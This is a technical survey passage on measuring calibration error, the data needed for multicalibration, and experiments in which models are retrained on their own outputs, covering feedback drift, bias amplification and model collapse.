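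An ordinary regression may not produce such a model. In an example from Kim and Perdomo, with one choice of their parameter, a decision raises the chance of success from 30% to 70% for one group and lowers it from 70% to 30% for another. Logistic regression on the group and the decision, without an interaction term, predicts 50% in every case, so it can't help choose between decisions. Their algorithm doesn't require guessing the right form of the model in advance. It works like the correction algorithm for multicalibration, but searches for a loss and a decision rule for which simulated and real losses differ. It stops after at most O(1/ε²) corrections.

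This requires data from an experiment that assigns decisions at random. The hospital's historical records would not be enough, because it treated every patient and has no data on survival without treatment. Randomising means withholding radiotherapy from some patients who might benefit, or giving it to some who will only suffer side effects. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also recommend an experiment, but for a finished model. The hospital gives some doctors, chosen at random, access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

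Kim and Perdomo's guarantee covers decisions that affect only the outcome of the person concerned. It doesn't cover borrowers who change their applications to get a better score, or tutoring programs where giving one pupil a place denies it to another. When people can change their features, finding the optimal model is hard even if we know exactly how they will react. Anagnostides and colleagues show that in this setting it can be computationally hard to find a model that no single small change would improve.

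## Measuring calibration error and the data needed to reduce it

The theorems so far treat an error such as δ or ε as known, but a developer who wants to train for calibration has to estimate the error from a finite sample. The most popular measure of calibration error is misleading for models that assign each case its own probability.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a prediction and the frequency of the outcome among cases with that prediction:

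ECE = E[ |E[y | p(x)] − p(x)| ].

If a forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain every day and it rains on 75% of days, the ECE is 0.15.

A tiny change in the predictions can make the ECE jump. For example, two cases might be equally common, one with outcome 0 and the other with outcome 1. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, so the ECE is 0. Predicting 0.499 for the first and 0.501 for the second is slightly more accurate, but the outcome is then always 0 when the prediction is 0.499 and always 1 when it is 0.501, so the ECE is 0.499. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, argue that neural networks often have a similar problem, because they rarely give two cases exactly the same probability.

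If every prediction in a sample is different, each has only one outcome, and the formula reduces to the average of |y − p(x)|. A forecaster who correctly gives slightly different chances of rain, all near 70%, would then appear to have an ECE of about 0.42. The absolute difference would also be a poor training target because it is not a proper loss.

Developers usually avoid this problem by sorting predictions into bins, such as ten of equal width, and comparing the average prediction with the average outcome in each bin. They can estimate this binned error from a sample, but its value depends on the choice of bins. In the two-case example, an even number of equal-width bins puts a boundary at 0.5, which separates the two predictions and gives an error of about 0.5. An odd number puts both predictions in the same bin, where their errors cancel. Błasiok and colleagues cite two studies in which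 the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated.

Wide bins can also hide errors. Suppose a model predicts 0.42 for people whose actual rate is 0.48, and 0.48 for equally many people whose actual rate is 0.42. A bin from 0.4 to 0.5 shows no error, because the average prediction and the average rate are both 0.45. Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting the bin boundaries at random and adding the bin width to the measured error. The sum is an upper limit on how far the model is from being calibrated. With ten bins of width 0.1, a measured error of 0.02 gives a limit of only 0.12. Narrower bins add less to the limit but leave fewer examples in each bin.

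### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose a standard for judging such measures. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change that would make a predictor p perfectly calibrated:

dCE(p) = min E|p(x) − g(x)|, over all perfectly calibrated predictors g.

In the two-case example, the only perfectly calibrated predictors are the one that predicts 0.5 for both cases and the one that predicts the true outcomes, 0 and 1. Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 are therefore 0.001 away from the nearest calibrated predictor. The ECE is never smaller than this distance, because replacing each prediction with the outcome frequency among the cases that received it gives a calibrated predictor, and the average change is the ECE.

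Calibration distance is hard to use directly. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. The distance also depends on the features, which a record of predictions and outcomes leaves out, so the same record can have different distances. Suppose a forecaster announces 40% on 60 days and 60% on another 60, and it rains on half of each. If the features reveal nothing more about the weather, the only calibrated forecast is 50% every day, at a distance of 0.1. If the features determine the weather, the forecaster could change ten rainy days from 40% to 50% and ten dry days from 60% to 50%. It would then rain on 40%, 50% and 60% of the days with those forecasts, after an average change of only 0.017.

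Błasiok and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation. They call μ a consistent calibration measure if powers of the distance bound it from both sides,

a · dCE(p)^s ≤ μ(p) ≤ b · dCE(p)^c,

for some positive constants a, b, c and s. Such a measure is small when the predictor is close to a calibrated one, and only then. The ECE breaks the upper bound and binned error can break the lower one. Squared loss breaks the upper bound too, since a calibrated forecast of 50% has a loss of 0.25. Błasiok and colleagues also prove that for any measure that uses only predictions and outcomes, s must be at least twice c.

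"Consistent" here describes a way of measuring error and is unrelated to Taori and Hashimoto's consistent calibration, which is a property of a learning algorithm.

### An error that training can reduce

The ECE is also the largest value of

E[w(p(x)) · (y − p(x))]

over all functions w with values between −1 and 1. The best w is 1 at predictions that are too low and −1 at predictions that are too high. In the two-case example, it jumps from −1 at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501. Smooth calibration error is the same maximum with one restriction, that the slope of w is at most 1. Between 0.499 and 0.501, w can then rise by only 0.002, and the error falls from 0.499 to 0.0005.

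| Predictions | ECE | 10 bins | 11 bins | Smooth error | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5, outcomes 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.499 and 0.501, outcomes 0 and 1 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 and 0.6, rate of one half after each | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1, or under 0.02 |
| 0.7 for everyone, rate of one half | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Gopalan and Hu give a short proof that the smooth error cannot jump. If the predictions change by d on average, the smooth error changes by at most 2d. The change in y − p(x) moves the expression by at most d, because w is never larger than 1. The change in w(p(x)) moves it by at most another d, because the slope of w is at most 1.

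Błasiok and colleagues prove that the smooth error is a consistent calibration measure. It is within a factor of two of the smallest distance from calibration compatible with the record of predictions and outcomes. If the smooth error is s, the true distance is at least s/2, but the upper bound is much looser, at 4√(2s). For example, when s is 0.001, the distance is between 0.0005 and 0.18. A linear program computes the smooth error of a sample. For a fixed predictor, the estimate from n examples is typically within about 1/√n of the true value.

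Binned error makes a poor training target because an optimiser can exploit the bin boundaries. With ten bins, moving the prediction of 0.501 to 0.4999 puts both cases in the same bin and removes nearly all the measured error, though the predictor is no better. The smooth error has no bin boundaries to exploit, and ordinary training already affects it. The slope of the squared loss at a prediction is proportional to p(x) − y, so the smooth error measures how much of that slope a smooth function of the prediction could explain. *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) uses this link to show that the smooth error on the training set falls as gradient-boosted trees are added. It also bounds the gap between the smooth error on training data and on new data, and the bound shrinks with more examples if the model family is not too complex.

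A developer can also add a penalty for miscalibration to the loss. One candidate is kernel calibration error, whose square is the average over all pairs of examples i and j of

(yᵢ − pᵢ)(yⱼ − pⱼ) · K(pᵢ, pⱼ),

where the kernel K measures how similar the two predictions are, much as in K29. Błasiok and colleagues show that the choice of kernel matters. The Laplace kernel, which falls off exponentially with the difference between the predictions, gives a consistent measure, but the common Gaussian kernel does not. Any such penalty has to accompany a proper loss, because predicting the overall average for everyone makes the calibration error zero.

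### Measuring the error across groups

In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) extend the distance measure to multicalibration and find that the obvious definition, distance to the nearest multicalibrated predictor, fails. Suppose a population has three equally common kinds of people, A, B and C, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and predictions must be calibrated on two groups, A with B and B with C. Predicting 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated because both groups average 0.5, so its distance is zero. If the probability for C is 0.801 instead, the second group's average becomes 0.5005. No single prediction for B can match both averages, so the only multicalibrated predictor is the true one, and the distance jumps to about 0.3. The change in C could be even smaller, so no finite sample can always distinguish the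 two cases.

An auditor could instead measure the distance from calibration in each group separately, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and report the largest result. That number stays close to zero in the example. But it does not measure how much the predictor has to change, because the changes that fix one group may be incompatible with those that fix another.

Derhake and colleagues remove the jump by also requiring calibration on the intersections of groups. B then counts as a group with a rate of 0.2, and predicting 0.5 for everyone has a distance of about 0.3 whether C's probability is 0.8 or 0.801. The new distance is the average of the ordinary distances from calibration within non-overlapping cells, weighted by cell size. An auditor can estimate it when there are a few large cells. But k groups can create nearly 2ᵏ cells, and Derhake and colleagues prove that the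 number of examples an audit needs can grow exponentially with k.

### How many examples multicalibration needs

Most results on how many examples learning needs measure error by multiplying each group's ECE by its share of the population and taking the largest result. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee for their correction algorithm required about 1/ε⁷ examples to reach an error of ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the best possible rate is 1/ε³ when the number of groups grows, even slowly, as ε shrinks. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its figures are useful mainly for comparison.

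| Requirement | Examples for ε = 0.1 | Examples for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | 100 | 10,000 |
| Calibration overall and multiaccuracy, random predictor | 320 | 100,000 |
| Calibration overall and multiaccuracy, fixed predictor | 460 | 215,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ordinary calibration needs relatively little data because the developer can estimate the overall average and predict it for everyone. A single prediction no longer works when the predictor must also be calibrated within each of a rich collection of groups, so it needs many prediction levels. With K levels, rounding causes an error of about 1/K, so an error of 0.01 takes about 100 levels. Each level needs about 10,000 examples to estimate its average to within 0.01, or about a million in total.

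The lower bound shows that every method needs at least about this many examples. In the proof, about m = 1/ε kinds of cases are arranged in a line, and their probabilities rise along it in small steps. A hidden code of about m bits determines the exact probabilities. The groups can approximate every division of the line into a left and a right part, so a multicalibrated predictor has to be accurate enough to reveal the code. Each example carries only about 1/m² bits of information about the code, so recovering it takes about m³ examples.

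With a few fixed groups, the developer can estimate an average in each cell formed by their intersections. Three groups create at most eight cells, so about 80,000 examples are enough for an error of 0.01. Ten groups can create 1,024 cells, which would require about ten million examples. The general methods need fewer examples at that point because the number they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the rate as (ln|C|)/ε² + 1/ε³, where |C| is the number of groups and ε is the error. For the 63 million groups defined by four of 100 attributes, at an error of 0.01, the first term adds only about 180,000 examples to the million from the second.

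Lu and colleagues also derive the two middle rows of the table, for predictors that are calibrated overall and multiaccurate within groups. This weaker combination is enough for several uses of multicalibration, including making one predictor serve many different losses. A random predictor needs fewer examples than a fixed one to achieve it, which surprised Lu and colleagues because randomness doesn't reduce the number needed for full multicalibration. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, had shown that a fixed predictor can reach the 1/ε³ rate for full multicalibration, so a developer who wants that guarantee need not give identical pupils different scores to reduce the data needed.

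Other statistics can require more examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies statistics that depend on one another, such as a mean and a variance. Multicalibrating both to an error of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ examples, or 100 million for an error of 0.01.

### Forecasting one case at a time

Online multicalibration, where an adversary may choose the outcomes, requires the same amount of data. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the total error over T rounds must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), which matches the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. At this rate, the average error after a million rounds is about 0.01, ignoring constants.

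Three groups are enough for the proof if membership may depend on the forecast. Each day the forecaster learns the true chance of rain, which cycles through about T^(1/3) values between 25% and 75%. With a million days, there are 100 values, and each comes up 10,000 times. Even if the forecaster always reports the true chance, the number of rainy days at each value will differ from the forecast by about 100 by chance, for a total error of about 10,000. In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can sometimes do better by moving forecasts away from the true chance so that errors cancel. The three groups contain forecasts well above the true chance, well below it and close to it, so forecasts moved away from the true chance produce errors in the first two. If groups may depend only on the features, calibrating on a small fixed collection of them is no harder than ordinary calibration, but about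 (ln T)³ groups are enough to restore the bound, up to logarithmic factors.

For ordinary online calibration, the best exponent is still unknown. It is at least 0.543, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) lowers the upper bound to just over 0.0037 below two thirds. At a million rounds, that improvement would reduce the error by about 5%. Smooth calibration is much easier, with a total error of order √T, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) addresses whether forecasters can do better. K29 also has an average error of order 1/√T. This is consistent with the bound for multicalibration because K29 handles only a fixed collection of continuous tests.

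### Small groups and scarce human labels

Because these rates weight errors by group size, an overall error of 0.01 allows predictions to be off by any amount in a group that makes up 1% of the population. Reducing the error in that group to 10 percentage points would take an overall error of 0.001, or about a billion examples at the general rate. Treating the group as a separate population requires far fewer examples. About 1,000 members would be enough, and a developer could find them among 100,000 randomly chosen people or recruit them directly.

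Retraining makes human labels scarcer relative to the rest of the data. With 1,000 human labels a round, a developer can estimate the smooth calibration error over the whole population to within about 0.03, but a group making up 1% of the population gets only ten labels, or one for each of ten prediction levels. Multicalibration to within 0.01 would take about a million labels, or 1,000 rounds. Pooling labels across so many rounds works only if people label the same way throughout and the model's predictions don't keep changing the outcomes.

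Labels sampled from the model cannot replace human labels in such a check, because they agree with the model's probabilities by construction. If the model predicts 60% where people apply the label 75% of the time, and 80% of the labels come from the model, the combined rate is 63%, so the error appears to be 3 points when it is really 15. A developer who cannot separate the two sources will underestimate the error, and the underestimate grows as the share of human labels falls.

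Limiting average drift takes less data than multicalibration because it requires only one test of one known statistic. About 1/δ² labels are enough, so 10,000 labels, human or machine, give a δ of about 0.01 in Taori and Hashimoto's theorem. The same number would give multicalibration only to within about 0.05.

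## Experiments that retrain models on their own outputs

Taori and Hashimoto's theorem limits average drift to a multiple of δ, the error between a model's outputs and its training data. To see how well the limit predicts actual training, they simulated data feedback in three settings: classifying pictures, labelling the people in photos and completing sentences. They ran each loop three times and averaged the results.

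### Estimating the error

Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model's error on new inputs that people had labelled. If people label 70% of a set of photos "female" and the model labels 90% "female", the estimate is 20 percentage points. This is a lower bound, because the true δ also has to cover every other possible labelling.

If drift stays below a bound calculated from this estimate, the first model's error was a good enough guide to the later rounds. Drift above the bound would be consistent with the theorem and would probably mean that later models made larger errors on data that already contained machine labels. Examining the first model alone cannot reveal those errors.

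### Dogs in a picture classifier

The first loop used CIFAR-5m, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as dogs, ships and trucks. An image generator produced the pictures and a classifier labelled them, so even the "human" labels in this experiment came from a machine. Taori and Hashimoto selected the pictures so that half showed dogs, and tracked the share that the model classified as dogs. They needed a large collection because each run began with 50,000 pictures and added 5,000 a round for 90 rounds, reaching half a million.

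The dog share rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and by 0.3 points when it labelled 50%. Both increases were well within the theorem's limits on drift for datasets of these sizes, which are 2.5δ and 1.7δ respectively after 90 rounds. Accuracy rose over the same period, by 1.6 points with 80% machine labels and 2.4 points with 50%, because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer who refused to retrain would have missed a larger gain in accuracy to avoid a very small drift.

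The classifier remained stable even though it did not sample its labels. Taori and Hashimoto attribute this to distributional generalization, the conjecture that classifiers that fit their training data exactly also reproduce its label frequencies within recognisable subgroups. The classifier also labelled more than nine in ten pictures correctly, which left little room for drift.

The bound was probably loose because later models, which had more data, made smaller errors than the first. To test this, Taori and Hashimoto let the dataset grow as before but trained each new model on only 50,000 pictures drawn from it at random, so that the errors would not shrink. The dog share then drifted further and came closer to the bound, but did not cross it. Most of the slack therefore seems to come from falling errors, and the rest of the calculation holds up. The result also matters to developers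 who train on a fixed-size sample of a growing archive, since their errors may not fall either.

Taori and Hashimoto found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with other networks, with ships in place of dogs, and with a dataset that was not synthetic. In one variation, dogs made up 18% of the pictures instead of half. The first model's error was then so small that chance differences between runs pushed the measured drift over the bound. This can happen because the theorem limits the average drift over all possible runs, and they did only three.

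Another variation stopped training early, so the network fitted its data poorly. This network was less accurate and predicted too many dogs, so for this task better training both raised accuracy and reduced the excess of dog predictions. When people supplied half of the new labels, the excess shrank over the rounds, possibly because later models had more data and trained for longer.

### Gender labels in photos

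The second loop had a much larger error from the start. It used imSitu, a collection of photos that people have labelled with an activity, such as cooking, and with the people and objects involved. Earlier research had found that 67% of the cooking photos were labelled "female", while a model trained on the collection gave that label to 84% of them. Taori and Hashimoto selected the activities for which 60% to 80% of the human labels were female, with 70% on average.

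Their first model labelled 90% of these photos female. After 16 rounds of feedback, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Even in the worse case, 20 of the 27 percentage points of final error were present before any feedback.

With an estimated δ of 20 points, the bound soon passes 100% and no longer rules anything out, so the experiment can't show whether the theorem gives the right size for the drift. The first model's error can still be a useful warning, since a developer who measured it would have known before releasing anything that the labels might become almost entirely female.

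The opposite happened for activities with mostly male labels. For activities where people had labelled 31% of the photos female, the share the model labelled female fell below 10% within 16 rounds. A developer who tracked only the share of women across all photos could miss both changes because they partly cancel out.

Taori and Hashimoto's 2022 preprint gives the size of the first imSitu dataset as 20,000 photos, but the 2023 version gives it as 50,000. The smaller number fits the other details better. Both versions describe tuning the model for datasets of up to 100,000 photos, which is exactly the size a run reaches if it starts at 20,000 and adds 5,000 in each of 16 rounds. Both also describe the bounds as reaching 100%, but if the runs had started at 50,000, the bound for the one with 50% machine labels would have been only about 97% in the last round. The discrepancy affects how fast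 the bound rises, but not the measured shares.

### Quotation marks and toxicity in generated text

The third loop compared two ways of generating text from the same kind of model. Taori and Hashimoto split sentences from the web in half and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the second half. They started with 20,000 sentences and added 5,000 each round, 4,000 of which the model had completed.

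A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In nucleus sampling, the program collects tokens, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities add up to 90%, then draws the next token from that set. This is close to plain sampling, except that improbable tokens are never drawn. Beam search approximates argmax prediction by looking for the most probable continuation as a whole. The program keeps ten partial continuations, tries every possible next token for each, keeps the ten most probable results and repeats.

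Taori and Hashimoto tracked the share of completions that a separate classifier flagged as toxic, and the average number of quotation marks. They chose quotation marks because the model's repetitive outputs were often long strings of them. The table shows the results after 13 rounds. The last column applies the theorem's exact sum to the rounded figures, which gives a limit of 1.96δ.

| Statistic and decoding method | Human text | First model | After 13 rounds | Furthest value the bound allows |
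|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks, beam search | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Quotation marks, nucleus sampling | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Toxic completions, beam search | 23% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 6% |
| Toxic completions, nucleus sampling | 23% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 6% |

Toxicity drifted downwards under beam search because the first model was already less toxic than the human text, and feedback lowered toxicity further. Taori and Hashimoto think this drift was partly offset because later models had more training data and matched the toxicity of that data more closely.

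Both decoding methods began with the same 8.5-point gap in toxicity, so they had the same estimated δ, but only one drifted. The first model's error therefore could not predict which method would be stable.

The quotation marks under beam search are the clearest case of drift beyond the estimated bound. Taori and Hashimoto say they had no reason to expect the bound to hold here. Beam search does not sample, and distributional generalization may not apply to language models, which developers usually don't train until they fit their data exactly. The error estimate, taken from the first model, was probably also too low. Once strings of quotation marks are common in the training text, a search for the most probable continuation may find them more often, so the error grows with the number of machine-written examples. The later δ would then exceed the first, which the theorem does not allow for.

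Larger versions of GPT-2 showed the same difference between the two methods. Beam search still strongly amplified repetition when the model wrote only 5% of the new completions. Deliberately overfitting the model to its training text removed most of this amplification.

### Gender gaps in models trained on synthetic biographies

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known in 2024 with experiments on generative models trained on their own outputs. Other experiments that year showed that keeping enough human data could prevent or reduce collapse.

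Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, asked whether social bias grows before a language model shows the usual signs of collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies the model had generated. In one version, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, so about half of the average text was human. In another, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. They also compared continuing to train the same model each round with restarting from an earlier checkpoint.

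In the bias test, each model chose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician, for human biographies it had not seen. The difference in accuracy between men and women was calculated for each of the 28 professions. The table shows the root mean square of these differences, an average that gives large gaps more weight, in percentage points, starting with the model that had trained once on human text.

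| Training after the first round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, completed biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted model, completed biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, whole biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
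| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the synthetic text widened the gap. With further training on human biographies, the gap stayed between 11 and 13 points, while every synthetic version raised it at some stage. But the paper reports no variation between runs, and attorneys and nurses account for about two thirds of the increase in squared gaps in the first row. For nurses, the gap in recognition rates favouring women over men grew from 9 points to 43.

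In the second row, the gap rises and then returns almost to its starting value. By then, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question, had fallen from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. A model that guesses treats men and women alike, so the gap may have shrunk because the model lost general ability, not because it became fairer.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias appears before the usual signs of collapse. The evidence for this order is weaker than the evidence that bias increases. They point out that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, improved while the gap grew. But they calculated it on each round's own training text, and machine-written text is often easier to predict. The MMLU scores don't establish the order either, because they also fell when the model trained only on human text, from 42%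 to 35%.

The model sampled its outputs at a temperature of 0.9, which makes sampling slightly unfaithful to the model's probabilities. Temperature changes the probabilities before each draw, and values below 1 favour the more probable tokens. At 0.9, probabilities of 67% and 33% become 68% and 32%. If a model were retrained only on its own outputs and learned their probabilities perfectly each time, the 67% would grow to 76% in five rounds.

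According to the paper, the later rounds used human text only as openings or as examples in the prompt, and each round replaced the previous synthetic biographies. Under those conditions the theorem does not bound drift, so an increase in bias is consistent with it. The experiment doesn't test the theorem directly, however, because Proskurina and colleagues measured how accurately the model recognised professions, while the theorem concerns statistics of the text the model produced.

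### Entropy as an early warning

In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) looked for damage that ordinary test scores miss. The main experiment retrained a small language model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. Generated stories made up a quarter of the training text in the first generation after the original model, and all of it from the fourth generation on.

Zhang measured the model's entropy on 2,000 fixed prompts. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens and low when it puts nearly all of it on a few. In five runs, entropy fell below half its original value after a median of four generations. Perplexity on human text rose above five times its lowest value and stayed there after a median of six. The fall in entropy came first in every run.

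The two-generation warning depends partly on the thresholds, which favour entropy because halving is a much smaller change than a fivefold increase. The pattern was similar when Zhang retrained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles, but in that experiment the numbers can be compared directly.

| Generation | Entropy, no human text from generation 4 | Perplexity, no human text from generation 4 | Entropy, 10% human text | Perplexity, 10% human text |
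|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 31 | 3.48 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23 | 1.69 | 33 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50 | 1.79 | 34 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 103 | 1.87 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208 | 2.21 | 30 |

In the first two generations, entropy fell by a quarter while perplexity improved, so a developer who looked only at perplexity would have thought the model was getting better. The early fall in entropy was informative here, but a developer who waited for the threshold from the other experiment, half the original entropy, would have noticed the problem late. Entropy did not fall below that threshold until generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its lowest point.

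With 10% human text, the model lost more entropy at first but then recovered part of it, and perplexity ended about where it began. This agrees with the theoretical results in which a steady supply of human data prevents runaway drift. In experiments on children's stories, Zhang tested a controller that reduced the share of generated text whenever entropy fell. It prevented collapse in all five runs, but so did a constant share of 27%, which gave slightly better final perplexity. Zhang chose that share afterwards to match the controller's average, and argues that a developer would not know the right value in advance. But a constant share of 50% also prevented collapse, so the exact value seems to matter less than keeping a substantial amount of human text.

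Models were harder to repair later in the collapse. Zhang took models from four points in one collapsing run and trained each of them briefly on a mixture with 0.5% human text. Afterwards, perplexity was 64 for the model from generation 2 and 124 for the one from generation 8. With 10% human text and four times as much training, all four recovered to between 37 and 41. Zhang changed both the amount of human text and the training length, so we can't separate their effects.

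The TinyStories model used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7, which distorts the probabilities much more than 0.9 does. Even ignoring the rare tokens that nucleus sampling removes, this temperature turns a 67% probability into 73% in one round, and into 95% after four rounds if each model trains only on the previous model's outputs and learns them perfectly. The theory would predict the falling entropy under such a rule. Even with a guarantee that its nurse share stays at exactly 67%, a model could produce less and less varied text unless the developer also tracked statistics that reflect variety.

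Zhang found a similar sequence in an image classifier that learned from its own labels on a fixed set of 5,000 pictures. Its accuracy declined over 25 generations, unlike that of Taori and Hashimoto's classifier. From the second generation on, Zhang used no human labels and heavily sharpened the machine labels before reusing them. These are the differences from Taori and Hashimoto's design that matter under the theorem.

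### Learning that settles on a wrong answer

Retraining can also stabilize while the model is wrong. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and school mathematics problems. They selected questions containing words such as "percent" or "ratio" and prepared two worked answers for each, one correct and one that ended by multiplying the correct result by 1.25.

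Training began with 200 steps on the wrong answers. Then, every 500 steps, the model answered all the selected questions again, and each question had a 20% chance of an update. An update put whichever prepared answer was closer to the model's own into the training set, but only if the model's answer was within 0.5 of it. The model answered using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. It never trained on the text it wrote.

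After 1,700 steps, accuracy on the selected questions had dropped from 67% to 13%, while accuracy on other questions had dropped only from 77% to 72%. The training loss had fallen by about 90% and was levelling off, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought the run was successful.

The feedback may have contributed little to this result. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model on fixed wrong answers, with no feedback, accuracy on the same kind of question fell to 11% after 1,000 steps. The feedback loop did not reduce accuracy more than this. The experimenters also introduced the error themselves, so the test shows that a loop can preserve a large error, but not that one would arise by itself.

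No person supplied new answers to the selected questions, so correct answers could return to the training set only if the model produced them. This fits the theory, in which a tagger that labels everyone a nurse is stable if it learns only from its own tags. However, Zhang and colleagues did not estimate δ or compare the drift with a bound.

Their experiments on correcting errors simulated a research system that used its current predictions to choose the next experiment. They selected 19 runs in which the system had wrongly concluded that one region of possibilities was better than another. Ten true measurements at random locations corrected none of these runs, while five near the neglected region corrected all of them. In Taori and Hashimoto's theorem, human labels arrive at random and only their number matters, so the theorem does not cover this effect of location. The experimenters knew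 where the mistake was, which a developer usually would not.

### What the simulations leave out

Apart from the 7-billion-parameter model, which chose between prepared answers, every language model in these experiments had fewer than a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Proskurina and colleagues warn that larger models may respond differently. A larger model might learn the data's probabilities more accurately and so have a smaller δ when it samples. The greater accuracy would not help much if the developer used beam search or a low temperature, because both distort even perfectly learned probabilities.

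The simulated users also follow a script. Real users might delete a completion full of quotation marks or begin to write like the model, but none of the experiments included real users.

In each loop, one model learns from its own outputs, whereas a training set from the web contains text and labels from many models. The models' errors could partly cancel if they differ, or reinforce one another if they are similar. Taori and Hashimoto also mention that one system's outputs could become another's inputs, for example when a model that matches images with text learns from machine translations. The inputs would then change from round to round, which their theorem excludes.

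The retraining experiments on photos and text also change only what is recorded in the data, so they can't test the theorems about predictions that change the outcome.

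## Tests of training methods that make outputs match the data

Sampling from accurate probabilities gives a model consistent calibration but lowers its accuracy, and most classifiers output the most probable label instead. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make a model's outputs match the label frequencies in its training data. Some classifiers appear to match these frequencies without being designed to.

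### Classifiers that reproduce label noise

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained a network to tell animals from objects. They used 50,000 photos from CIFAR-10, a standard ten-class dataset, and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects. They trained the network until it matched every training label, including the false ones. On new photos, it called roughly 30% of the cats objects and classified the other animals almost normally, although the training labels never identified which animals were cats.

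A classifier that minimised its expected errors would label every cat an animal, since 70% of the training cats had that label. In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a varying share of one class as a second class. An error-minimising classifier would give the second label to none of the new photos of the first class if that share was below 50%, and to all of them if it was above. Instead, the share of new photos that the network gave the second label rose roughly in step with the share in the training data.

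The 1-nearest-neighbour classifier shows how a deterministic rule can behave like a sampler. It gives each new photo the label of the most similar training photo. If that training photo shows a cat, it has a 30% chance of being labelled "object", so about 30% of new cat photos get that label too. The randomness comes from the training labels, so the same photo always gets the same answer. Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that networks that fit their training data exactly depend on nearby training examples in a similar way.

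Voting weakens the effect. If three classifiers each independently label a cat as an object 30% of the time, their majority vote does so 22% of the time, and the majority vote of eleven such classifiers only 8% of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal found that ensembles of networks, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and nearest-neighbour classifiers that use several neighbours all behave much more like argmax prediction. A developer who combines several models to improve accuracy may therefore make the loop less stable.

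### Which groups a classifier can match

A classifier can reproduce label frequencies only within groups it can recognise. Nakkiran and Bansal take a rule L that sorts inputs into groups, label n random inputs with their groups, and train the classifier on those labels. L is a distinguishable feature with error ε if the trained classifier correctly predicts the group of a new input with probability at least 1 − ε. The definition uses only the inputs, not the labels of the original task.

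Distributional generalization is the broader idea that a classifier's outputs have similar distributions on training data and new data. Under the relevant conjecture, if a classifier f fits its training data exactly, then for every distinguishable feature L with error ε, the distributions of (L(x), f(x)) and (L(x), y) are within ε of each other in total variation distance.

AlexNet, an early image network, illustrates this on a dataset with 1,000 categories, 116 of them dog breeds. It names the right category only 56.5% of the time but separates dogs from everything else with 98.4% accuracy. Terriers make up 22.4% of the dogs, and AlexNet labels 20.9% of the dogs as terriers, though it often picks the wrong ones. This is much closer than the conjecture requires. Even if proved, the conjecture would guarantee little about small groups. Dogs are only about 12% of the photos, so an error of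 1.6% of all photos would allow a discrepancy of about 14 percentage points among dogs.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture only for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, with a small extra error. If the groups are recognisable, a new photo and its nearest neighbour belong to the same group except with probability ε. Replacing the photo's group with its neighbour's therefore changes the distribution by at most ε. If the neighbours of random photos are distributed like random photos to within η, then a neighbour and its label are distributed like a fresh training example to within η. The total discrepancy is therefore at most ε + η.

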